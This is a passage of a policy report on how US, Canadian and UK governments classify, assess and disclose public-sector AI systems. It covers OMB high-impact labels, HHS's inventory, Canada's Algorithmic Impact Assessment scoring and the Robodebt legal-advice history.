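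Agencies review these decisions differently. The Department of the Interior (2025) made its chief AI officer responsible for the process of identifying and documenting high-impact uses and for tracking them centrally. Transportation relies on its review committee. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer reviewed each use and decided whether it qualified, according to the glossary of the DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial guide to the department's inventory. FedScoop reported that Antoine McCord held that job in autumn 2025 and was also the department's chief information officer. The department listed 238 uses, so his staff probably prepared most of the decisions.

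OMB requires an independent review only for uses that an agency has already labelled high-impact. If an agency wrongly decides that a use is not high-impact, that decision is reviewed only if the chief AI officer takes an interest or the agency's own procedure provides for a review.

### The 2025 figures

Agencies reported 3,611 uses in OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 and labelled 445 of them (12%) high-impact. They examined another 110 that were presumed high-impact and decided they were not. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, gives the counts by agency. The table's last column shows the share each agency called "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" in 2024, under the Biden administration's similar labels.

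| Agency | Uses, 2025 | High-impact | Share, 2025 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% | 63% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% | 52% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% | 19% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% | 4% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% | 16% |

Reports give different growth rates for the inventory because OMB published two totals for 2024. In mid-December, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) counted 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. By 23 January, OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses at 41 agencies. The earlier count left out Justice, Transportation, Education and the National Credit Union Administration, whose 376 uses account for the difference. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use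 cases in 2025* used the December total and got growth of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used the more complete January total and got 69%, which is the better figure.

The late additions also reduced Veterans Affairs' share of the uses flagged as risky, from 64% in the December count to 41% in January, because Justice alone added 124.

Government Executive also reported 56 submitting agencies for 2025, while Brookings and AI Analytics both counted 41 in OMB's data. The higher number may include agencies that sent OMB only a list of everyday uses or a notice that they had no AI. The count of 41 is the right one for comparing individual entries.

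The fall from 16% to 12% does not necessarily mean officials became more lenient, because NASA accounts for roughly a third of it. NASA's change in reporting added 407 uses, almost none of them high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share fell from about 17% to 14%.

### Two uses out of 447

Health and Human Services (HHS) reported more AI uses than any other agency but labelled only two of them high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop she was surprised, since the definition covers effects on human health and safety and the department has "a category in high-impact built for them". Both uses are identity checks rather than medical tools. One would check adults who apply to care for unaccompanied migrant children, and the other checks people's identities for the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

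How low the number looks depends heavily on the benchmark.

| Assumption | High-impact uses at HHS |
|---|---|
| What HHS reported | 2 |
| The combined rate of all agencies except HHS, Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security (2.6%) | 12 |
| All 13 of HHS's rebutted presumptions had stood | 15 |
| The government-wide rate (12.3%) | 55 |
| The Veterans Affairs rate (58.6%) | 262 |

The Veterans Affairs rate is the least useful of these, because its figure of 262 shows how HHS would look if it were mostly a hospital system. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and a spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that a large proportion of its AI uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The medically relevant functions of such devices are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. HHS pays for care, funds research and regulates drugs, but treats far fewer patients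 itself. According to Brookings, 45% of the Veterans Affairs inventory supported health and medical services, compared with 20% at HHS.

The government-wide rate has a similar problem, though it seems fairer. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security reported 86% of all high-impact uses, so the figure of 55 largely reflects hospitals, criminal investigations and border control. The other agencies are a more ordinary comparison group, though they include NASA and its research projects. At their rate, HHS would have 12 high-impact uses, still six times what it reported.

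The 13 rebutted presumptions are the only benchmark that uses HHS's own inventory. If officials had accepted all 13, HHS would have had 15 high-impact uses, or 3.4%, slightly above the rate at the more ordinary agencies. That would close only about a quarter of the gap with the government-wide rate. Most of the gap comes from the other 432 entries, which HHS neither labelled high-impact nor listed as presumed high-impact.

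HHS also rebutted the presumption unusually often. It removed 13 of the 15 uses (87%) that were either high-impact or presumed to be, while other agencies removed 97 of 540 (18%). These rates are approximate, because an agency can label a use high-impact even if it is not on the presumed list. The difference is still large enough to suggest that HHS staff read the test more narrowly than most, or that HHS's uses had a weaker claim to being high-impact.

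Two tools at HHS's Health Resources and Services Administration are examples of entries with no recorded presumption. One would use generative AI to review applicants' essays for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". The other would review documents to determine whether clinics and other sites can employ members of the scholarship programmes. HHS flagged both in 2024, but in 2025 it did not list either even as presumed high-impact. Both were still in development. An official could argue that a scholarship is not a "critical" federal benefit, the word OMB uses in its list of presumed high-impact uses, but HHS published no such argument because it had no presumption to rebut.

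HHS staff had little guidance from their own department. In HHS's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), issued less than three months before the inventory was due, acting chief AI officer Clark Minor wrote that the department was working with its divisions to identify uses that might be high-impact. It still expected to develop "clear metrics" for evaluating them. In the meantime, officials in each division probably had to rely on OMB's definition and their own judgement.

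HHS also flagged few uses before the current rules: only four of 271 in 2024, under a different president and with different labels. That makes it harder to attribute the 2025 figure entirely to the new administration's enthusiasm for AI. The nature of the department's work or a habit among the staff who compile its inventory could explain both years.

### The refugee office's tools

Two of the four uses that HHS flagged in 2024 belonged to the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied migrant children. Both ran on a system from the software company Palantir, and HHS labelled them "safety-impacting".

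One system handles information about children whom border officials have separated from their parents. A legal settlement requires Customs and Border Protection to send the refugee office certain details about the parent and the separation, but these arrive as a block of free text, sometimes with some missing. According to the 2024 entry, HHS's *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, the AI extracts the details and identifies gaps, and the office's intake staff do the final review and ask border officials for anything missing.

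In 2025, HHS wrote that the tool was presumed high-impact but did not meet the definition. HHS reasoned that the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its outputs are not a principal basis for a relevant decision. The published descriptions show little change in what the tool does. Staff already had the final review in 2024, so human review alone cannot explain the new label.

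A change in the rules might explain the difference. Brookings describes the Biden-era labels as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The Biden-era definition also used the words "a principal basis", but the looser phrase determined which uses were presumed to qualify. A tool that organises the facts about a separated family could significantly influence what staff do next without being a principal basis for it. On that reading, HHS staff could apply both sets of rules in good faith and reach different answers.

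The other tool deals with "notices of concern", reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care. The office received hundreds a day and had a backlog, which HHS attributed to understaffing on the team that reviews them. In the 2024 entry, HHS's *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, the AI would turn the text into structured fields and recommend which notices staff should read first, "but not make decisions".

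The 2025 inventory has no entry with that title. It has a very similar one, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", which covers extracting details and checking that forms are complete, and does not mention prioritisation. HHS again wrote that the use was presumed high-impact but did not qualify, and gave almost the same reason as for the other tool.

The change in the description matters because prioritisation was the strongest reason for the safety label. If a report that a child is being beaten waits behind 400 less urgent ones, the delay can cause harm even though an employee eventually reads every report. If HHS dropped prioritisation, the downgrade is much easier to defend. But HHS may instead have kept it and described the tool differently, or replaced the tool. HHS's 2024 entry had an identification number, but FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff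 ‘shortage’* found that the department left such numbers out of its 2025 inventory, so readers cannot confirm that the two entries describe the same system.

Structured data can affect the order of work even if the software doesn't rank the notices. Staff with a backlog will probably sort the notices by whichever field seems most urgent, and a notice would then fall down the list if the software had failed to extract the injury it reports. The output could therefore count as a principal basis for a decision, depending on how the team uses the fields, but neither entry describes that.

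Homeland Security also labelled a comparable tool "not high-impact". The DHS AI Explorer's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes software that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) staff find and act on urgent tips from the public more quickly. HHS might therefore have reached the same conclusion even if it had kept prioritisation in the description.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the margin of error for tools affecting separated children was "extremely low". He questioned whether HHS's use of the principal-basis test was a "faithful reading" or an "opportunistic" one, and complained that the published justification was only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union also complained that outsiders cannot check the agency's conclusions without the full analysis. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about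 its inventory.

These criticisms apply more strongly to the explanation than to the label. Two sentences could be enough for a tool that only copies names and dates into a database, but these two don't show what staff do with the results or what changed after 2024. HHS could have explained both without revealing anything about a particular child.

### Labels that changed around the deadline

Several agencies revised their inventories around the 3 April 2026 compliance deadline. An agency could comply by completing the practices, retiring the tool, moving it back to development or a limited pilot, or deciding that it was not high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives examples of each.

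Veterans Affairs mostly completed the practices. It filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others to pre-deployment or retired them. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot. The Labor Department, which had not classified its uses before, published an updated inventory with one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

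The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two deployed uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. These are general tools for building chatbots and for office work, so the original label may well have been a mistake. The Environmental Protection Agency removed the label from a records management system, and the agency's remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements. The earlier label was recent, as EPA first released its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) on 10 February and posted a revised file on 7 April.

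HHS, Justice and Homeland Security posted no update in time. Homeland Security published one in July, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared with the January version. These are some of the changes:

| Use | Change | Reason published |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection's mobile identity tool for travellers | High-impact to presumed but not high-impact; safeguard answers deleted | None |
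| Search of visa applicants' data | High-impact to presumed but not high-impact | It works as an advanced search, and no decision rests mainly on its output |
| The Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine" for screening | Raised to high-impact; safeguard answers added | None |
| ICE's licence plate capture tool | Deployed to pilot; safeguard answers deleted | None |

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the travellers' tool perhaps "the most troubling entry", because the agency had completed its assessments and then deleted the evidence of them. His criticism of the disclosure is fair, but the completed assessments make avoiding work a weaker motive for the downgrade. Removing the label would still spare the agency later duties such as monitoring and appeals.

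The licence plate tool looks more like a case of avoidance. It had been operational since September 2025, its safeguard answers had all been "in-progress", and the change could bring it under the exemption for pilots. The change was legitimate, though, if ICE actually shrank the programme and the chief AI officer certified it.

Bowman also thought the entries looked as though several people had checked them in different ways and all signed off. Wirtschafter saw "variability in who's filling these out". Both were judging from the published file, so this is only their impression of who did the work. It is still useful evidence about staff influence because the entries came from one department, under the same leadership and definition.

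### Missions, an unclear test or avoidance

Different missions explain much of the variation between agencies. NASA's explanation is plausible because software in a research project is not usually used to make decisions about people. The agency also told FedScoop that it had closely examined three possible high-impact uses. At Veterans Affairs, medical devices account for many of the high-impact labels. But differences in mission cannot explain why HHS removed the label from a tool that the same office was using for much the same purpose.

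More of the individual changes are consistent with honest disagreement over the test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that whether an output is a principal basis for a decision "can be really hard to tell", because many AI systems inform a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Asking that would also make many more systems count as high-impact, including some that only tidy up data.

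The best evidence on how often labels changed comes from Brookings, which matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight uses gained the label for the first time, including some for diagnosis and health care billing. If officials were just trying to escape the safeguards, there would probably be more downgrades and hardly any upgrades.

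The downgrades still outnumber the upgrades by four to one. More than half of the downgrades relied on the principal-basis test, and nine were law enforcement uses at Justice, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. The matching also covers only 207 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024, and a tool with a new title, such as the one for notices of concern, would not match. If agencies were more likely to rename the tools they downgraded, the 85% is too high.

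Avoidance is the hardest explanation to test because it can leave the same record as an honest correction. A deadline makes officials recheck labels they may have chosen in a hurry, so some of the April changes would have happened even if no one wanted to avoid safeguards. Officials can also avoid safeguards without meaning to deceive anyone. A programme manager who thinks an impact assessment is pointless for a data-extraction tool has a motive to find the principal-basis argument convincing without looking for the best argument against it.

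Different missions probably explain most of the difference between HHS and Veterans Affairs, and the unclear test probably explains many of the individual downgrades. Even so, a count of two is not very convincing for a department with 447 uses, some of which affect vulnerable children. Avoidance may explain part of the rest, as may a lack of staff time and the missing metrics. The public record does not show which officials made these decisions or whether the chief AI officer questioned any of them.

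OMB can ask for the written notices to chief AI officers, which would help distinguish honest readings from avoidance. An honest reading would be more likely if the notice was written before the agency began an impact assessment and accurately described how staff use the tool. Avoidance would be more likely if an official wrote it in the last week of March, after a failed test or with the assessment half finished. OMB could also remove the names from fifty entries and ask staff at several agencies to classify them, which would show how much of the variation between agencies remains when everyone judges the same systems.

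## Carrying out impact assessments and granting waivers

US agencies assess an AI system only if they first decide it is high-impact. In Canada, a federal department that wants software to make or support a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score then determines which safeguards apply. Canadian officials therefore use their judgement in about a hundred answers, while US officials mostly have to interpret the phrase "high-impact".

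The requirement comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government operations, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. The directive took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from a simple set of rules to a neural network. Having an official make the final decision doesn't exempt a department from the questionnaire, though the department might still argue that its tool doesn't assess clients at all.

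### How answers become a level

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risks and 41 about the steps a department takes to control them.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
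| **Total risk ("raw impact score")** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

Questions about data can add slightly more points than questions about the effects of a decision. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which would place it in only the second of four levels. Any real system would also score points in other areas, but because of the weights, its level depends heavily on technical details that a programme manager may not know.

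A department can deduct 15% from the raw impact score if its mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, or 62 of the 77 points. Lower mitigation scores do not reduce the impact score.

The final percentage score determines the level. The duties in the next table follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft released for comment in November 2024. The section numbers in the 2026 guidance differ from the draft's, so the adopted wording may also differ in places.

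| Level | Score | Outside experts | Final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | General | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may decide | General | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A human must decide | Recurring, with technical content | Deputy head |
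| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A human must decide | Recurring, with technical content | Treasury Board |

An assistant deputy minister is a senior executive, and the deputy head is the department's top official. At every level, the department's duties include consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision. From Level II upwards, it must also analyse how the system affects different groups of people and give a personal explanation to anyone it refuses.

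### Two answers that lower the level

A hypothetical tool recommends whether to approve applications for a disability benefit. The team's first draft of the questionnaire gives it 88 points, or 52%, which puts it at Level III.

Two of the answers are matters of judgement. One question in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) is whether the effects of the decision are reversible. The team chose "difficult to reverse" because an applicant might lose a flat while waiting for an appeal. A colleague prefers "likely reversible" because a successful appeal restores the payments. The other question is how long the effects could last. The team chose years, but most appeals finish within months, which is also an option.

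The Secretariat's guidance gives the maximum for each area but not the points for each answer. If each change is worth two points, the score falls to 84, or 49.7%, and the tool drops to Level II. Three duties then fall away:

- A human no longer has to make the final decision.
- The deputy head no longer has to approve the system, and an assistant deputy minister can do so.
- Staff no longer need recurring training on how the system works, and general training is enough.

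The department must still consult an outside expert and explain refusals to applicants. If it later removed the official from the process, it would also have to update the assessment, and reporting full automation might raise the score again. But until then, the department would not need the deputy head's signature.

The team could reach the same result through the mitigation questions. With 88 risk points and 60 mitigation points, the tool is at Level III. If the team promises to publish its process for testing the data for bias and to log every case in which an officer overrides the tool, its mitigation score reaches 62, provided each promise is worth at least one point. The deduction then lowers the risk score from 88 to 74.8, or 44%, which is Level II.

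The deduction can lower the level of any system with a raw score of 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149. Outside those ranges it makes no difference, except for a few scores that depend on rounding. An assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Public Services and Procurement Canada had a raw score of 54 and a final score of 46, which fits a 15% deduction. It was at Level II with or without the deduction.

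This second route is less worrying than the first because the promised measures would improve the system. However, at the design stage, many of the form's mitigation questions are about what the team *will* do, so the team earns points for its intentions. The department must complete the form again before launch, when the same questions are about what the team *has* done.

The Secretariat also tells teams to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since an unconfirmed safeguard earns no credit, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. A team that never asked whether the system's effects could last for years may get a lower risk score than a team that asked and found that they could. An official who spends a week finding out the answers can therefore raise the project's level, which colleagues may not welcome. Some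 questions partly correct for this by including an "unsure" option and a box for the reasons.

None of this proves that departments manipulate their scores. They must publish the completed form, including their written reasons for choices such as reversibility, so the public can criticize weak reasoning. The Secretariat can also ask for supporting documents. Still, anyone can fill in the questionnaire online and see the level it produces, so a team that lands just above a threshold will know which answers it could change to lower its level.

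Scores from different years are hard to compare because the Secretariat keeps revising the form. One employment insurance system scored 30 and was rated Level I, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. Another scored only 27 but was rated Level II, according to its own *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The two departmental teams probably used versions of the form with different maximum scores.

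### Who fills in the form and who checks it

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment, but probably answers few of the questions personally. The Secretariat recommends a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the design of the system, and most members of such a team would be mid-level. The form asks for the respondent's name and job title, but one of Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists a unit, "Human Capital Management – Data Modernization", under "Name of Respondent".

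Several specialists can then influence the answers. Departmental lawyers must be involved from the concept stage, before the department builds or buys anything. Privacy officials should review the form before publication, and diversity specialists can advise on how the system might affect different groups. A team in the Secretariat helps departments interpret the questions. But departments still assess themselves, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out.

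Outside review, called peer review in the directive, begins at Level II. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department that commissions the review selects the reviewers, who may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a contractor. The department must publish either the full review or a plain-language summary before launch. Under the 2024 draft, reviewers were also to examine the assessment itself, which would let them challenge an answer about reversibility. They have no veto, though, and a department that dislikes their conclusions can publish a summary instead of the full review.

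A department's own answers determine whether a system is rated Level I, the lowest level, and a Level I system needs no outside reviewer who might dispute those answers. The US rule on independent review has a similar gap.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment using artificial intelligence AI to automate candidate evaluations* gives the Secretariat's own pilot, which used AI to evaluate job candidates, a score of 28, or Level I. Candidates could ask for another selection procedure and challenge their results, which are reasonable grounds for a low rating. But the United States presumes that pre-employment screening tools like this one are high-impact.

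According to its assessment, the Level I employment insurance system with 30 points has a safeguard in which officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file. The rules at the time required no public notice for Level I systems, so a client who did not know about the system might have had no reason to ask. The 2024 draft would largely close this gap by requiring a plain-language notice at every level.

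The first goal of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) was to "increase and verify" compliance by departments. The Secretariat proposed that assistant deputy ministers approve each assessment and send it a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. It would then publish an annual overview. The signature would make a senior official answerable for the summary, but the people who wrote it will usually be the ones who know whether it is true.

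These reviews are also unusually good evidence of staff influence, because at least one has named authors. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, listed the directive's scope and departments' reasons for automation among the problems to address. The Secretariat's later summary of that review includes a wider scope and a new assessment of the reasons for automation. These officials therefore worked on changes that every department then had to follow. The documents don't show their grades, what their superiors altered or whether other analysts would have raised the same points.

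Some proposals were later dropped. In autumn 2024, the Secretariat suggested asking whether a system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. The spring 2025 text has separate questions about how effective the system will be and how serious its impacts are, but the team no longer has to weigh one against the other. The dropped question was the only one of the three that could have led a team to conclude that the project wasn't worth doing.

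Departments publish the finished assessments on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. The immigration department released one in November 2025 for a model that helps assess applications to extend study permits, and updated the record in March 2026. The update could reflect a change to the system, a scheduled review or a corrected typo.

### The UK's public records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires much less analysis. Public bodies fill in a template explaining how and why they use an algorithmic tool, for publication on the government's website. The template produces no score or graded safeguards. Officials mainly decide whether a tool is in scope and how much to disclose.

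A tool is in scope if it significantly influences a decision process with public effect or deals directly with the public. This test is closer to the Biden-era US wording than to the stricter principal-basis test, so it should cover more tools that only inform a decision. Officials can still withhold information that might cause harm. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lists examples of such harm, including prejudicing law enforcement, damaging someone's commercial interests and helping people to game a system.

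The government published the standard in November 2021, but departments rarely used it until it became mandatory. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in early May 2025, six from the first two and a half years and 53 from the following 12 months.

| Date | Records published | Where the figure comes from |
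|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| 8 May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| Later in May 2025 | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

The January figure appears in the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, concluded that too few departments were reporting and that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It also doubted whether the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which oversees the standard, had "sufficient leverage" over the rest of government.

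The government responded in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) that it aimed to publish records by the end of the year for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. Departments met the target in December, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. *Designing transparency for government AI* also reports that they met it, and gives the total as 125. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* has since counted 136 records from 73 public bodies.

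This is real progress, nearly a fourfold increase in about 15 months. But the Government Digital Service's claim to now have a "full picture" of central government goes too far. The target excluded arm's-length bodies (the semi-independent agencies that run many services) and tools that departments identified after March 2025. Departments made the lists themselves, so if an official overlooked a tool in 2024, the department could meet the target without publishing a record for it.

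The total is also a poor measure of how well the standard covers risky tools, because it counts every record equally. One record describes the supercomputer that the Met Office uses to forecast the weather, and another describes a tool that selects garages for inspection because they may be breaking the rules on vehicle testing.

The Government Digital Service also made a less visible change that may matter more, updating its internal guidance for the officials who approve digital spending. They now check compliance with the standard whenever a proposal is above the spending threshold and someone has flagged it as AI. This gives a mid-level official a reason to ask about transparency while the department still needs the money. Cheap tools and unflagged ones will not be checked, much as small purchases go unreviewed in US cities.

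The wider programme has been slower. In May 2026, the department's permanent secretary, its top official, wrote to the committee about its recommendations. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the letter moved most deadlines from early 2026 to autumn 2026 or later, mainly because of resources and the work of embedding changes across government.

Australia had a similar problem with a simpler requirement. Since February 2025, its agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many of the statements were hard to locate or contained little information, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

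### Reviewers, waivers and the power to stop a project

Under M-25-21, an agency's independent reviewers can advise but not stop a project, and only its chief AI officer can grant a waiver. Canada's reviewers can't stop a project either, but they are more independent in one respect, since they can come from outside government and some version of their findings becomes public. US reviewers are colleagues of the people they review and may depend on the same managers for promotion. But they probably know the agency's systems and data better, and they can raise a problem before anyone has to write it down.

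The officials who can stop an AI system are usually more senior. In Canada, a deputy head can refuse approval at Level III, and the Treasury Board can at Level IV. An American chief AI officer can refuse a waiver, which leaves the programme to comply or stop using the system. Mid-level staff influence these decisions mainly through what they put in the file. For example, a deputy head will probably sign after reading that "stakeholders raised no significant concerns", but will probably ask why the privacy office objected if the file mentions that it did so twice.

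The number of waivers is a poor measure of how strictly agencies apply the rules. A programme manager who finds the appeals requirement impractical can ask for a waiver, but arguing that the system isn't high-impact takes less paperwork. Few waivers could therefore mean that agencies comply, or that officials dispute the high-impact label instead. To tell which, one would also have to count how often agencies rebutted the presumption that a use was high-impact.

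Requesting a waiver can also be more responsible than reclassifying a system as not high-impact. A waiver keeps the system in the high-impact category, leaves the other required practices in force and identifies the senior official who approved the exception. An analyst who persuades a manager to request a waiver instead of the reclassification the manager wanted may protect more people than a reviewer who writes a critical comment.

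Reviewers also need to get involved early enough and know enough to be useful. The Canadian directive requires departments to consult lawyers at the concept stage, but outside reviewers need only report before launch, by which time the department may have spent most of the budget. Johnson and colleagues found in interviews in seven US cities that privacy and IT staff could get involved even later, because departments could buy small systems without telling them.

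People with AI skills are also scarce. The UK's Public Accounts Committee cites a National Audit Office survey in which 70% of government bodies said that difficulty recruiting and retaining them was a barrier to using AI. About half of the digital and data roles advertised in civil service recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. These figures cover all AI and digital work, so they don't show how many assessors are missing. But someone who can judge whether a supplier's accuracy test is meaningful can usually also build systems, and departments keen to adopt AI may well assign that person to build them first.

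An assessor without that knowledge can still check that every box contains an answer, but will find it much harder to notice that the team tested the system on the wrong population. The Canadian form asks whether the training data represent the clients, and a confident paragraph from the supplier may satisfy an assessor who doesn't know what else to ask for.

### Signs that an assessment changed nothing

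An assessment is useful if it leads someone to redesign a system, add a safeguard or abandon the project. A few signs suggest that it did none of these:

- The department completed its first assessment after signing the contract or building the system.
- The final answers match the design-stage answers word for word, although the team tested the system in between.
- The score is just below a threshold, and the reasons for the most debatable answers are a sentence long.
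- The form still describes safeguards in the future tense after launch.
- A published summary of a peer review contains no recommendations, or the department never responded to them.
- The system has gained new functions, but the assessment has the same date as before.

The first sign is the strongest because a signed contract limits what the department can still change. It isn't conclusive, since a team may have considered the same risks informally before buying anything. Matching answers may also mean the team got the design right the first time.

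Outsiders can't easily check for the second sign. Canada's guidance tells departments to complete the assessment at the start of design and again before launch, but only requires them to publish the final results. Comparing the two versions would show whether the team added an appeal route, dropped a sensitive data source or merely improved its wording, but a journalist or researcher would have to request the earlier one from the department. The Secretariat could make this comparison possible by publishing both versions, which would create no new paperwork for departments.

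Some assessments happen early enough to influence a tool's design. Public Services and Procurement Canada completed one for its pay assistant while the tool was a prototype running on synthetic data. The prototype couldn't yet affect anyone's pay, and the department could still have changed almost anything about it. The published result doesn't show which features, if any, the department changed because of the assessment.

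In the United States, Veterans Affairs and the State Department withdrew a few high-impact systems around the April 2026 deadline. The requirement to assess and document these systems very likely prompted some of the withdrawals. But an agency may retire a tool because an assessment found a serious fault, because the paperwork took more work than the tool justified, or because hardly anyone used it. Only in the first case would an assessor's findings have changed the outcome, though retiring a faulty tool protects the public whatever the reason.

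The UK's Government Digital Service reports that in March 2026 it evaluated whether the transparency records increase public understanding and trust. Whether writing a record leads officials to change a tool is a separate question. An official who has to explain in public why a model uses a person's postcode may decide to remove the postcode, and the published record would then not show that the model had ever used it. The best way to find such cases is to ask the people who filled in the forms what they changed before submitting them, and to check their answers against earlier drafts.

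## When leaders overrule staff or remove them

An official who finds a serious fault in a system needs someone with authority to act on it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether anyone did. Scandals and lawsuits are the main exception, because inquiries and courts can demand drafts, emails and testimony. But governments seldom hold inquiries into warnings that turned out to be wrong, so these cases can't show how often leaders are right to overrule their staff.

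### Legal advice on Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts automatically, using simple arithmetic rather than machine learning. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits, and the department asks for money back. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on calculating income.

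Government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, set out the idea in an internal minute in June 2014 without mentioning the law as an obstacle. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, the Department of Social Services heard about the plan in October and sought its own legal advice. In November, the lawyers advised that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation".

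Social Services told Human Services that the law would have to change, and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, learned of that advice in early 2015. Yet the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards treated new legislation as unnecessary. In a passage quoted by the blog North Coast Voices, the Royal Commission called this an unexplained "complete reversal of the legal position". It also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison has disputed the findings against him.

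Public complaints in early 2017 gave both departments another chance. Mark Gladman, a deputy general counsel at Human Services, testified that he raised concerns that year, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). Neilson (2023) recounts in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in September the legal team at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging while others were questioning whether it was lawful. In 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, five years after the first legal advice. In 2020 it reduced to zero every debt based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised, according to a summary published by the financial regulator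 APRA (2024).

People at several levels could have acted differently:

| Who | What they had | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| In-house lawyers, 2014 | Advice that averaging conflicted with the legislation | Asked to check the legal wording of the final Cabinet proposal |
| Policy staff handling the proposal, 2015 | The earlier advice and a draft that contradicted it | Attached the advice, or withheld their approval until someone explained the change |
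| Senior executives | Authority over the drafting and access to ministers | Warned the minister in writing and sought an independent opinion |
| The minister | Notice that the law would have to change | Asked why the later version disagreed |
| Departmental lawyers, 2017–18 | Public complaints, the 2014 advice and later the outside draft | Had the opinion finalised and pressed for a decision on it |

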